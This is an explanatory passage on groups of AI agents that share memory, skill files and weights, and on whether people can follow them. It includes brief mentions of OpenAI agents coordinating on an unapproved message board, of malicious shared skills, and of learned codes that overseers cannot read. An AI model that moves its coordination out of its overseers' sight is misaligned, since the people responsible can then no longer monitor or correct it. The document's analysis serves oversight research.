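# Groups of AI agents that share memory and learned state: what they can do together and whether people can follow them

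## What agents can share, and what would count as a new capability

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a goal, tools and some form of memory. The model produces an action, such as a search query or a line of code. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input. Developers can run many agents on one project at once, and all of them may be copies of the same model.

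People who work together have to describe or demonstrate what they have learned. Agents can use words too, but software can also copy the numbers inside a model, the records of its training, and the intermediate results of a computation that is still running. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list such copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and expect the advantage to grow as computers improve. This raises the questions of whether a connected group can do things that a single model cannot, and whether people can still tell what the group is doing. These questions already matter in practice. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved.

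### One agent, one task

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its web shop charges some customers twice.

The model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets them before the task begins, and in ordinary use they do not change during the task.

The context is the text the model can read at a given step. At first it holds the company's request and a description of the available tools. When the agent opens the payment code, the surrounding program adds that code to the context, and it does the same with every later action and result. The context also holds the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the developer or the agent has to choose what to keep.

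The model processes the context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand entries long. That list is the hidden state. The layer then multiplies the hidden state by parts of the weights to get three shorter lists: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To bring in information from earlier in the text, it compares the query of the current token $t$ with the key of every token $i$ up to that point, and adds up the values in proportion to how well they match:

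$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti} v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. This operation is attention. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. The store is the KV cache. It holds the content of the context in a processed form, and that form depends on the weights: a different model would compute different numbers from the same text. It is also bulky. A model with 32 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token at two bytes a number, adds about 131,000 bytes to the cache for every token. The token itself, as English text, takes up four or five.

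After an hour, the agent finds that the shop sends a second charge whenever the bank takes more than thirty seconds to reply. It fixes the code and writes a note about the cause to a file. The file is an outside memory store, as a database or searchable archive would be. When the task ends, the program discards the context and the KV cache, and the weights haven't changed, so only the note and the fix remain from the agent's work.

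Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one step of such a loop as

$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, \mathcal{Q})$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, $o_t^i$ is what agent $i$ observes at step $t$, $m_t^i$ is what it retrieves from memory, and $\pi_i$ is the policy, in effect the model, that turns these into the action $a_t$. The survey describes three memory operations. Formation extracts useful information from the agent's work, evolution merges it with older entries or removes stale ones, and retrieval returns what is relevant to the current step. The formula doesn't tie the store to one agent. If a second agent, working on refunds the next day, retrieves the note about the slow bank, the store is a shared memory.

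### Four things that agents can exchange

| Kind of sharing | What one agent sends | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written memory | Notes, messages, plans, files | Until someone edits or deletes it | Yes, entry by entry |
| Weights | A copy of the model's parameters, or a change to them | Until further training alters them | No |
| Training histories | Records of what an agent tried, what happened and how training changed it | As long as the record exists, and longer in any model that trains on it | The record mostly yes, its effect on a model no |
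| Internal states | Embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model first converts tokens), hidden states or KV caches | Usually one task, unless software saves them | Not directly |

Agents usually share information in writing. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) treats natural language as the core medium through which language-model agents coordinate. Hu and colleagues find that memory in explicit units such as text is the most common and most studied form, and they describe it as typically transparent and easy to edit. A supervisor who finds a false entry in the web shop's notes can correct it, and every agent that reads the file afterwards gets the correction.

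The weights contain no such entry, because training spreads what it teaches over a very large number of parameters. But a copied model has every skill of the original, and if the developer also copies the saved memory, the new instance starts with the same past. Genewein and colleagues add that identical copies can pool their learning as it happens. In training, software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. If a thousand copies work on a thousand different tasks, the software can average their gradients and apply the result to all of them, so each copy also learns from the others' tasks. This only works between models of the same build.

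Different kinds of models can share a training history, because the receiving model learns from the record and does not need matching parameters. But records are incomplete, and Genewein and colleagues caution that observing someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning how to decide. For example, a log might show that an agent restarted a server and the fault disappeared, but omit the on-screen warning that prompted the restart. A model trained on many such logs may learn that restarting fixes faults in general, when it fixed only the ones that came with the warning.

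Internal states last the shortest time of the four. Hu and colleagues place most engineering of the KV cache outside agent memory, because it changes how one model works internally and usually carries nothing over to the next task. They count it as short-term memory when a system uses it to preserve important information through a single task. Passing a cache to a second agent saves that agent from processing the same text again, provided that it runs the same model or an extra component converts the cache for its model.

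### What "qualitatively different" could mean

The claim that a connected group is qualitatively different from a single model can mean that the group does more work in the same time, that it gets better results than a single model using equal computation, or that it has a property none of its members has. These claims need different evidence, and people often offer evidence for one as if it settled another.

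The easiest gain to show is more work in the same time. If the web shop has a hundred days of payment logs, a hundred agents can read one day each and finish in roughly a hundredth of the time. They find what one agent would have found by reading for longer. But when a fraction $s$ of a job must be done in sequence, $N$ agents need at least $s + (1-s)/N$ of the original time, so a job that is one-tenth sequential can never go more than ten times faster. In practice, adding agents can even reduce performance. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review research on human and AI groups and conclude that performance first rises with group size and then falls, as the effort of coordinating cancels out what each new member contributes.

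The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes collective from quality superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains quality by comparing humans with other animals. A larger group of chimpanzees can gather more fruit, but no group of any size has produced a proof in algebra. According to the guide, collectives are especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and completed in parallel.

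A system counts as a collective superintelligence because of how much it achieves, even if it has no thought that a single member could not have had. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* points out that corporations are the closest familiar case, although Bostrom reserved the term for something much more powerful than any present-day human group. A car maker does more engineering than any one engineer could in a lifetime, much of it by dividing the work. So a group of agents could finish a year's programming in a day, which would matter a great deal to the economy, and still fail on every problem that its members can't solve individually.

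There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this distinction. Bostrom's forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but he thought each could eventually lead to the others. A large enough collective might, for instance, design a mind of higher quality. Genewein and colleagues also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. They set the threshold at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Quantity could be enough to meet that standard, but the gain would still come from quantity, and a single model with the same total computation might meet it too.

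To test whether a single model with equal computation would do as well as a group, researchers use a compute-matched comparison, in which both may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens. The group starts with a handicap because its members use part of that amount to communicate with each other. If each of ten agents writes a 1,000-token report and reads everyone else's, the reading alone uses 90,000 tokens. With a hundred agents, it uses 9.9 million.

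*Superintelligence 5* argues that a group should never win on these terms, because one sufficiently fast mind could do in sequence whatever many minds do in parallel, without needing to communicate. The guide then raises the objection that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that one fast system could try different approaches at different times. Whether a group has an advantage therefore depends largely on whether a single model actually varies its approach or keeps returning to its first idea. A group of copies of one model may also lack diversity. Genewein and colleagues attribute the strength of human organizations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that specialization brings, and they regard it as an open question how far a group of identical models, perhaps with different instructions, can gain anything similar. They observe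 that specialization in today's systems is often superficial and that the efficiency gains often come from parallel work.

A group can also have a property that none of its members has, and this property need not be an improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that groups of agents can develop a systematic preference for one convention through interaction, although the same agents show no preference when researchers test them alone. A large enough committed minority, about 2% of the group for some models, can then overturn the convention. Examining one agent would not reveal this bias, but the bias does not make the group any better at solving problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes group capabilities that emerge from group goals that emerge, because a group could come to pursue a goal regardless of how capable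 it is.

Group-level properties can also be useful. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports that Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that human teams' performance across a range of tasks had more to do with how well members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) looks for something comparable in AI groups using synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts provide jointly but none provides alone. The paper treats synergy as a relation between parts and whole, and does not attribute human-like thought to the agents. It draws cautious conclusions about when and how reliably synergy appears. Even a firm finding of synergy would not show that a group outperforms a single model given the same amount of computation, since a tightly integrated group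 can still do worse.

### When people cannot follow

A group can also be hard to follow without being especially capable, and the difficulty can have quite different causes.

One cause is that there are too many messages to read, even though each is in plain English. An adult reads about 14,000 words an hour. If a thousand agents each write 2,000 words an hour, about 140 people would have to read without a break to keep up, and none of them would see everything. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could in some quite literal sense "talk" to every employee, which would remove the layers of summary through which human organizations pass information upward. Those layers are slow, but they also produce the reports that outsiders read. Supervisors can search the messages, sample them, or have another model summarize them, but if they rely on a summary, they won't see what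 it leaves out.

An unfamiliar code is a problem even when the messages are few and short. In a learned code, agents settle what their signals mean through training or repeated interaction, without relying on human convention. Two agents might come to use "7 7 3" for a locked file. A person can log every symbol and count how often it occurs and still not know what it means, and adding more readers would not help. A record of the situations in which each signal appears and what the other agent does next might help, if the meanings stay the same long enough to collect one.

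Hidden states and KV caches are long lists of numbers, with no words or symbols to look up, and small differences in the numbers may or may not matter. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence that humans communicate slowly, so they have to compress what they know into coarse abstractions that others can share. Machines with fast channels, he argues, may not need such abstractions and may form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data does seem to give models some grasp of human concepts, but they leave open whether that is sufficient. If Lawrence is right, some of what one agent passes to another as hidden states or caches may have no short equivalent in English. To learn what such a message conveys, a researcher has to experiment, for example by altering the numbers and checking whether the receiving agent acts differently.

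## Shared written memory

A developer can set up a shared written memory without access to any model's internals, and agents that run different models can all use it. The agents don't have to run at the same time, since one can read what another wrote a month earlier.

### From one agent's note to another agent's action

In the web shop, an agent has found that a slow reply from the bank causes the second charge. It calls a tool that adds a note to the shared store. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, represent such a write as

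$$w = (a, c, s, t, p)$$

where $a$ is the agent that writes, $c$ is the content, $s$ is the scope (which agents may see the note), $t$ is its place in time and $p$ is its provenance, a record of where the content came from.

The store then indexes the note. In a common design, a small model converts the whole text into one list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The next day, the refund agent queries the store to find out why order 4471 has two charges. The software converts the question in the same way and finds the notes with the most similar lists. Similarity alone could return a note that is out of date or that this agent isn't allowed to see. In the design of Margalit and colleagues, the software therefore drops notes outside the agent's scope, resolves conflicts between older and newer notes, attaches each remaining note's origin and returns the notes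 in ranked order.

The surrounding program adds the results to the refund agent's context. The agent reads about the thirty-second delay, checks the bank's log for order 4471 and issues the refund without repeating the hour of investigation. If it finds the same fault at another bank, it writes that down too, and the next agent starts with both notes.

### One common store or several

A developer can give all the agents one store, or give each agent its own and copy changes between them. Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao compare these designs on the blog Computer Architecture Today. With a common store, agents can quickly reuse each other's knowledge, but they can also overwrite it or read outdated versions. Separate stores keep agents from interfering with each other and work better for large groups, but their contents become inconsistent unless something synchronises them. Most real systems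 combine private working notes with selected shared files.

Even two agents sharing one file can overwrite each other's changes. Suppose a stock file contains the number 10, and agents A and B both read it. A sells three units and writes 7. B, which still has 10 in its context, sells two and writes 8. The file now shows eight units when only five remain, and no error message appears. A stale read happens when an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. If a third agent read the file at the start and now accepts an order for nine units, it has promised goods that the shop doesn't have. With separate stores, a stale read can also happen whenever an agent acts between a change and the next synchronisation.

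*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of four agents working on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them read version 3 of a shared database description, which specifies the database system PostgreSQL. Another agent then switches the description to SQLite and saves it as version 4. The first two finish a migration script and a set of tests for the wrong database, but nothing looks broken because each piece of work is internally consistent. Khan's software logs which version each agent fetched. When an agent submits work that depends on an old version, the server rejects it, and the agent has to read the new version and try again.

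Without such protection, four agents writing to one shared entry silently overwrote each other's changes in all 20 of Khan's trials. But preventing lost writes does not make the contents consistent. When several agents wrote into the same document, a language model judge found contradictions in 100% of the results with the protection on and 85.6% with it off. The protected version kept every contribution, including those that conflicted. The log also doesn't record what an agent still has in its context from earlier, and in Khan's main multi-agent test it captured only 26.1% of reads within a single step.

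Database engineers have long had methods for keeping numbers consistent, but Yu and Zhao argue that agent memory is harder to keep consistent because an entry may be a plan or a summary, the agent may have been guessing when it wrote it, and two entries can contradict each other in meaning without touching the same record. Margalit and colleagues encountered a case of this in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them build. A filter rejected new notes that closely resembled existing ones before the software that looks for contradictions could check them. Such a filter can discard a corrected address as a duplicate because it differs from the old address by only a few characters.

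The theory is also recent. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, the March 2026 paper that grew out of the blog post, stated that nobody had formally defined consistency for such memories. By June, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) could cite a first formal hierarchy of consistency guarantees.

### Facts, logs, lessons and skill files

Hu and colleagues divide memory by its use into factual memory, experiential memory (which improves problem-solving) and working memory for the current task. In the web shop, "the bank can take more than thirty seconds to reply" is a fact. A log of every step the agent took to find that out is the fullest record, but it takes the longest to read. A lesson condenses the log to "for double charges, check the bank's response times before the payment code." The lesson is quick to retrieve, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence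 was.

A skill file sets out a whole procedure. It is usually named SKILL.md and may come with scripts and reference documents. The agent first sees a short description and loads the full instructions only when a task seems to match. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,133 public skill files, explains that the file has to be brief enough to load this way, precise enough for the agent to pick it at the right moment, and concrete enough to guide the work. Open standards now let a developer write a skill once and share it across agents from different providers, according to *Skill Transfer* (2026).

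One agent's skills can help another a lot, but not reliably. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent Hermes scored 37.24% on a set of tasks without skills, 48.02% with skills written by people, and 51.90% with skills from the MUSE-Autoskill agent. With skills from the coding agent Codex, it scored 37.01%. *SkillGen* (2026) tested skills from one model on another in 120 combinations. The skills improved the receiving model's score by more than five percentage points in 42% of the combinations and lowered it in 30%. The strongest models did not always write the most useful skills. On ALFWorld, a test with simulated household tasks, skills from the small model Qwen-2.5-7B helped most on average.

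These tests may overstate how much skills help, because experimenters often hand the agent the right file. In practice the agent must find that file in a library, and *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that comparing the right skill with no skill cannot measure that difficulty. It is also unclear how much a skill helps an agent that already remembers one of its own successful attempts.

### Whom to trust and what to keep

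An agent may treat the contents of a shared skill as instructions to follow. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* cites an analysis of 150,108 skills that found 620 malicious ones. A harmful idea can also stay in a memory file long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. So a shared store needs rules about who can read and write, and a way to trace each entry.

Margalit and colleagues tested whether MemClaw could identify who wrote its notes and control which agents could read them. They created 50 chains of notes, each four derivations deep, and the service correctly identified the writers in all 50. However, the access rules let an agent obtain notes meant for other agents in the same organisation by requesting them by identifier. The company fixed this gap during the study.

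The Mesh Memory Protocol, which Xu (2026) describes in *Mesh Memory Protocol*, has no common store. Each agent keeps its own memory and decides which notes from others to admit. Every note has the same seven fields: focus, issue, intent, motivation, commitment, perspective and mood. Each field $f$ contains text and a list of numbers $v_f$ that represents its meaning. The receiver compares this list with $\hat v_f$, a weighted average of what it already holds for that field:

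$$\delta_f = 1 - \cos(\hat v_f, v_f), \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_f \alpha_f \delta_f}{\sum_f \alpha_f}$$

The weights $\alpha_f$ depend on the receiver's role, so a compliance agent gives more weight to commitment and focus. With the default settings, the receiver skips a note as redundant if every $\delta_f$ is below 0.10. Otherwise it admits the note if $\delta_{\text{total}}$ is at most 0.25, admits it with caution up to 0.50 and rejects it above that.

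This rule measures how close a note is to what the agent already holds, not whether the note is true, so it could admit a familiar error and reject a surprising discovery. A learned version of the gate can decide differently. In one example, which Xu prints in full, the gate admitted a received note with a total of 0.61.

The receiver never stores the incoming note itself. It writes its own version of what it accepted and lists the original as the parent. The parents, their parents and so on are the note's ancestors, and this record helps with a problem that plain text hides. Suppose agent A blames the bank, B restates A's claim, and C restates B's. When C's note reaches A, it looks like independent confirmation. A's software checks whether

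$$\text{ancestors}(c) \cap K_A \neq \varnothing$$

where $c$ is the incoming note and $K_A$ is the set of notes that A has produced. If the two overlap, A is hearing an echo of its own claim. The same record determines what to keep, because notes without live descendants expire while the ancestors of live notes stay.

There is little evidence that the protocol works in practice. Most of it comes from Xu's own one-person company, where three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, worked together to produce training data. In one episode, an agent proposed replacing the validation method set in the written plan. A second agent agreed, but the third told them to stop, citing the plan, and the other two reversed their decision without human help. Xu did not compare the protocol with agents exchanging ordinary messages, and accepts that such messages would be enough for three agents on a limited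 task. The notes are not individually signed, so the author's name on a note is only as reliable as the connection that delivered it. The printed note also lists itself as its own parent because of a software fault that Xu later corrected.

### EpiCon: a memory bank that two systems build

*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different agent systems can use and extend the same memory. The study combined two harnesses (the surrounding programs that run an agent), Codex and DeepSeek-Harness, with two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B. The tasks involved images, such as documents, charts, geometry problems and transit maps.

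The bank holds lessons from earlier attempts. Each lesson consists of written guidance, the conditions under which it applies and, where useful, a region of the original image. One two-billion-parameter model revises the guidance and picks the image region. Another sorts the lessons into a tree, with lessons from single questions at the ends and summaries or general rules on the branches above. For a new question, this second model selects rules, a specific lesson or nothing. Sorting the lessons improved results on ParseBench, a document-reading test, where Codex with Qwen scored 57.1 without memory, 52.2 with the lessons in a flat list and 67.3 with the tree.

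Zeng and colleagues tested whether a system gains from another system's experience. They froze a memory bank that Codex with Qwen had built from 1,000 questions, then had other systems use it on new questions, with one attempt each. Averaged across eleven benchmarks, Codex with Gemma improved by 3.2 points over no memory, and DeepSeek-Harness with Qwen improved by 4.2. This is good evidence of transfer, since only the model or only the harness changed and the receiving system had contributed nothing to the bank. DeepSeek-Harness even gained more from this bank than from one it had built itself, which added about 3.0 points.

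It is less certain that the second system then improved the bank for the first. One harness built a bank from 1,000 questions, the other used and extended it on 1,000 more, and the first was tested with both versions. With the extended bank, Codex's score rose from 53.5 to 55.7 and DeepSeek-Harness's from 53.4 to 56.6. But the extended bank drew on twice as many questions, and no test had the first harness process the extra 1,000 itself. The gains could therefore come from more experience, regardless of which harness gathered it. Zeng and colleagues describe them as the overall effect of evolving and expanding the bank.

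More than half of the Codex gain also comes from one benchmark, MP-DocVQA, where its original bank had lowered its score. Codex scored 79.5 there without memory, 66.1 with its own bank and 80.3 after DeepSeek-Harness extended that bank. The average gain across the other ten benchmarks is about 0.9 points. Both harnesses ran Qwen, so the test does not show two different models improving a bank for each other.

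### Agent communities on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. The forum Moltbook opened for such agents in January 2026. For *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) followed Moltbook and several smaller platforms for a month. Their Moltbook data covers 167,963 registered agents, 23,980 posts and 232,813 comments.

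Agents passed on working material as well as opinions. One agent published a warning about a weakness in a shared skill file. Within 24 hours another had built a tool to check for it, and others suggested improvements. Many agents also organized their memory the same way, with a long-term file of selected insights, daily logs, notes on tools and separate skill files.

OpenClaw ships with a long-term memory file, daily logs and skill files, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents probably started from this common template. The similarity therefore may not show that the agents learned a good design from one another. Taking part in Moltbook was also partly a default. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that Moltbook arrives as a skill file, which tells the agent to fetch instructions from the site every 30 minutes and to "be the friend who shows up".

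People shaped much of the rest. Owners write the files that set an agent's character and behaviour. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that these files stay on private machines, where researchers studying the forum can't read them. Early on, a flaw in the site's software also let people post as agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

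A single researcher coded the observations of Chen and colleagues, who also ran agents on the platforms. They present the results as a source of research questions and did not measure whether any agent got better at its work. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt another agent to act. That figure comes from a word list, so it measures how common instructions were but not how often agents followed them. Moltbook is good evidence that agents exchange procedures in public on a large scale, but weak evidence that they do so of their own accord. The board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026 is better evidence on that question.

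### Learning while the weights stay fixed

None of these systems needs to retrain the model that performs the task. In the formula $a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, \mathcal{Q})$, the policy $\pi_i$ stays the same while the retrieved memory $m_t^i$ changes. The refund agent acts differently on Tuesday because its context contains a note that did not exist on Monday. As agents add notes, the group can draw on more experience.

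The knowledge is therefore in the store, and deleting the store removes the improvement. If the developer replaces the model, the store remains. Zeng and colleagues found that an existing EpiCon bank also helped Codex with the stronger model GPT-5.6-Luna, raising its score on the mathematics test MATH-Vision from 51.2 to 57.2. But a note helps only when the software retrieves it, it fits into the context and the model can apply it. A weak model may be unable to carry out a procedure even when every step is written down.

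Because the notes are text, people can read and correct them, and can trace each one to its writer if the system records who wrote it. How the system selects notes is harder to inspect because it depends on comparisons between lists of numbers and, in EpiCon, also on a small model's judgement. To explain why an agent acted as it did, a supervisor therefore needs both the notes and a record of which ones the agent retrieved.

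## Shared weights and training histories

Training changes an agent's model, whereas a note in a shared store changes only what the agent reads. The trained weights are a file of numbers, so software can copy them or combine them with the results of other training. Agents can also share records of how they improved, so that others can repeat a useful change without receiving any weights.

### Hinton's argument about digital copies

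Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the training methods behind today's neural networks, thinks this gives digital machines a large advantage over brains. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) compares digital computers with analog hardware that exploits the physical quirks of each device. What such a device has learned is tied to it and disappears when the hardware dies. A younger device can learn to mimic the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this education "a slow and painful process", and people face much the same limits.

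Thousands of identical digital models can each study a different dataset and then pool the results by averaging their weight changes. Geoffrey Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this, in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people, according to the lecture summary in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*.

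The trillion bits measure the size of the message, not how much the copies have learned. The two halves of the conclusion also need different support. Averaging clearly lets a group of copies take in more data in the same time. Working through the arithmetic helps show whether it also lets them learn anything that one model could not have.

### What averaging does, and when it fails

Engineers already average weights in federated learning, where many phones or hospitals train one model together. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, describe the usual arrangement: each device computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a central server, which combines the updates from all of them. The raw data never leaves the device. The standard rule for combining $K$ trained copies is a weighted average,

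$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the full list of weights of copy $k$ after training, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on and $n$ is the total. If one copy of the web shop's model trains on 300 refund cases and another on 100, the first counts for three quarters of the result.

Suppose that all copies start from the same weights $w_0$ and take a single training step of size $\eta$. Copy $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over its own examples and moves to $w_k = w_0 - \eta g_k$. Putting this into the rule gives

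$$w = w_0 - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$$

The sum on the right is the average gradient over all $n$ examples, so the group ends up with exactly the weights that one model would have reached by taking one step on all the data. In this simplest case, Hinton's mechanism makes learning faster because the copies work in parallel, but the group learns nothing that the single model would have missed.

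In practice the copies usually take many steps between exchanges, because sending weights uses a lot of bandwidth. After the first step their weights differ, so each copy computes its later gradients at a different point and the equality holds only approximately. How well the average performs depends on how far apart the copies' weights have moved.

A very small network shows how badly averaging can go wrong. It has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by its hidden weight and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an output weight. Network A has hidden weights (2, 0) and output weights (2, 0), so it computes

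$$2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(2x) + 0 \cdot \text{ReLU}(0) = 4 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$$

Network B is A with its two units swapped. Its hidden weights are (0, 2), its output weights are (0, 2), and it also computes $4 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$. For an input of 3, both answer 12. Their average has hidden weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 1), and computes

$$1 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x) + 1 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x) = 2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$$

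For the same input, the averaged network outputs 6, half the correct answer, even though the two original networks gave identical outputs. A uses only its first unit and B only its second, so averaging mixes a unit that matters with one that does nothing.

Swapping B's units back before averaging would solve the problem here. But a layer with only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing makes two large models that start from different random weights learn the same one. They may also divide the computation differently among their units, so that no reordering would make them match.

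Copies that start from the same weights avoid most of this problem, because each unit begins with the same role in every copy. Suppose two copies of A train on different data. One moves its first hidden weight and first output weight from 2 to 2.2, and now computes $4.84 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$. The other moves both to 1.8 and computes $3.24 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$. Averaging their weights gives a network that computes $4 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$, very close to the average of their outputs, $4.04 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$. This is why Hinton specifies copies of exactly the same model.

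Averaging copies of a model can fail when they have learned incompatible things, even if they started from the same weights. If one copy trains for a shop that accepts returns for 14 days and another for a shop that accepts them for 30, the averaged model may follow neither policy reliably. Researchers call this interference, and it is one reason to keep what a model learns for each task separate.

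### Task masks in L2D2-C

Sending a whole model also means sending a lot of data. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. Several research groups have therefore frozen most of the network, given every agent the same frozen part, and let the agents exchange only a small addition for each task. Because the frozen part, called the backbone, does not change, the agents keep a common starting point.

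Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, built such a system, called L2D2-C. Its agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards, not language models. They all have the same backbone of random weights, which training never changes. For each task, an agent learns which weights to keep by learning a score for each one. Weights with scores above zero stay on, and the rest are turned off. With backbone weights (0.7, −0.7, 0.7) and scores (0.3, −0.1, 1.2), for example, the mask is (1, 0, 1) and the network uses (0.7, 0, 0.7).

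When an agent starts a task, it sends all the others the task's identification number and its current performance. Agents that have seen the task before and do at least 10% better reply with their scores. The first agent then requests the mask from the best of them and continues training from it. It repeats the query at intervals, in case another agent now performs better. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of agents, but each query is very small, and the number of mask requests grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

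Nath and colleagues compared groups of one, four and twelve agents. On 16 navigation tasks in which the agent moves through a tree of images, the ratio of a group's total reward to a single agent's peaked early at roughly the number of agents, or about twelve for the group of twelve. The ratio then shrank as the single agent slowly learned all the tasks. The groups reached most performance targets above about 30% of the maximum faster than the single agent by a factor greater than the number of agents, which is more than parallel work alone would give. Part of the excess may arise because agents keep the best of several independently trained masks. On three grid-world tasks the speed advantage was smaller, although twelve agents escaped poor solutions in which the single agent and the group of four got stuck.

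The group also performed almost as well on a bad network, until communication stopped altogether. With every connection working, each agent sent about 2,706 queries and received 28.4 masks on average. When the experimenters blocked 95% of queries, agents sent 136 but still received 15.9 masks, because an agent that failed to get through kept learning and tried again later.

L2D2-C required someone to tell each agent which task it was facing, which is often unrealistic. It also did not achieve the possible saving in bandwidth. A mask of ones and zeros takes up 1/32 of the space of a backbone with 32-bit weights, but L2D2-C sent the full scores so that the receiver could keep training them.

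### Finding help from related tasks

*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) describes MOSAIC, a successor that needs no task numbers and lets agents learn from tasks that merely resemble their own. An agent takes 128 records of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and matches them against 50 reference points that all agents share to produce a list of numbers that characterizes its task. It requests a mask from another agent only if their two lists are similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.5) and the other agent is earning more reward.

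The agent then blends the incoming masks with its own. If $r$ is its current reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and it has received $K$ masks, the starting proportions are

$$\beta_{\text{own}} = 0.5 + 0.5r, \qquad \beta_{\text{each other}} = \frac{0.5(1 - r)}{K}$$

An agent that earns nothing gives half the weight to its own mask and divides the other half among the other agents' masks. An agent that already earns the full reward uses only its own mask. Further training adjusts these proportions along with the agent's own mask. When the experimenters replaced this rule with a fixed half-and-half split, performance dropped sharply at each exchange and then recovered.

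The main test used 28 tree tasks in four unrelated sets, each with seven levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the chance of finding the reward was as low as about eight in a billion. Agents that shared masks reached a total return of 26.0 out of 28 and failed on two tasks on average. They solved the levels in order, using masks from easier tasks to help with harder ones. Isolated agents reached 9.6 and failed on 18 tasks, solving the two easiest levels and part of the next. When the sharing agents did not select masks by similarity, their total return fell to 20.1.

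Here the connected agents solved tasks that the same agents could not solve alone, although both groups had the same number of agents and the same training algorithm. This is stronger evidence that sharing helps than a gain in speed would be. But the isolated agents on hard tasks had to learn them from scratch. A single learner that worked through each set from easy to hard might have built up the same skills, and Nath and colleagues did not compare MOSAIC with such a learner on these tasks.

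A different test, with 14 grid-world tasks, compared MOSAIC with single models trained on many tasks at once. MOSAIC scored 11.67 and the best of these models scored 8.83. MOSAIC agents that never communicated scored 10.78, so less than one point of the lead came from sharing. Most of it came from giving each task its own mask, which prevents interference. Communication mainly helped late in training. The sharing agents reached 75% of the maximum after 119 rounds, and the isolated agents after 291.

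### SKILL and its 102 image tasks

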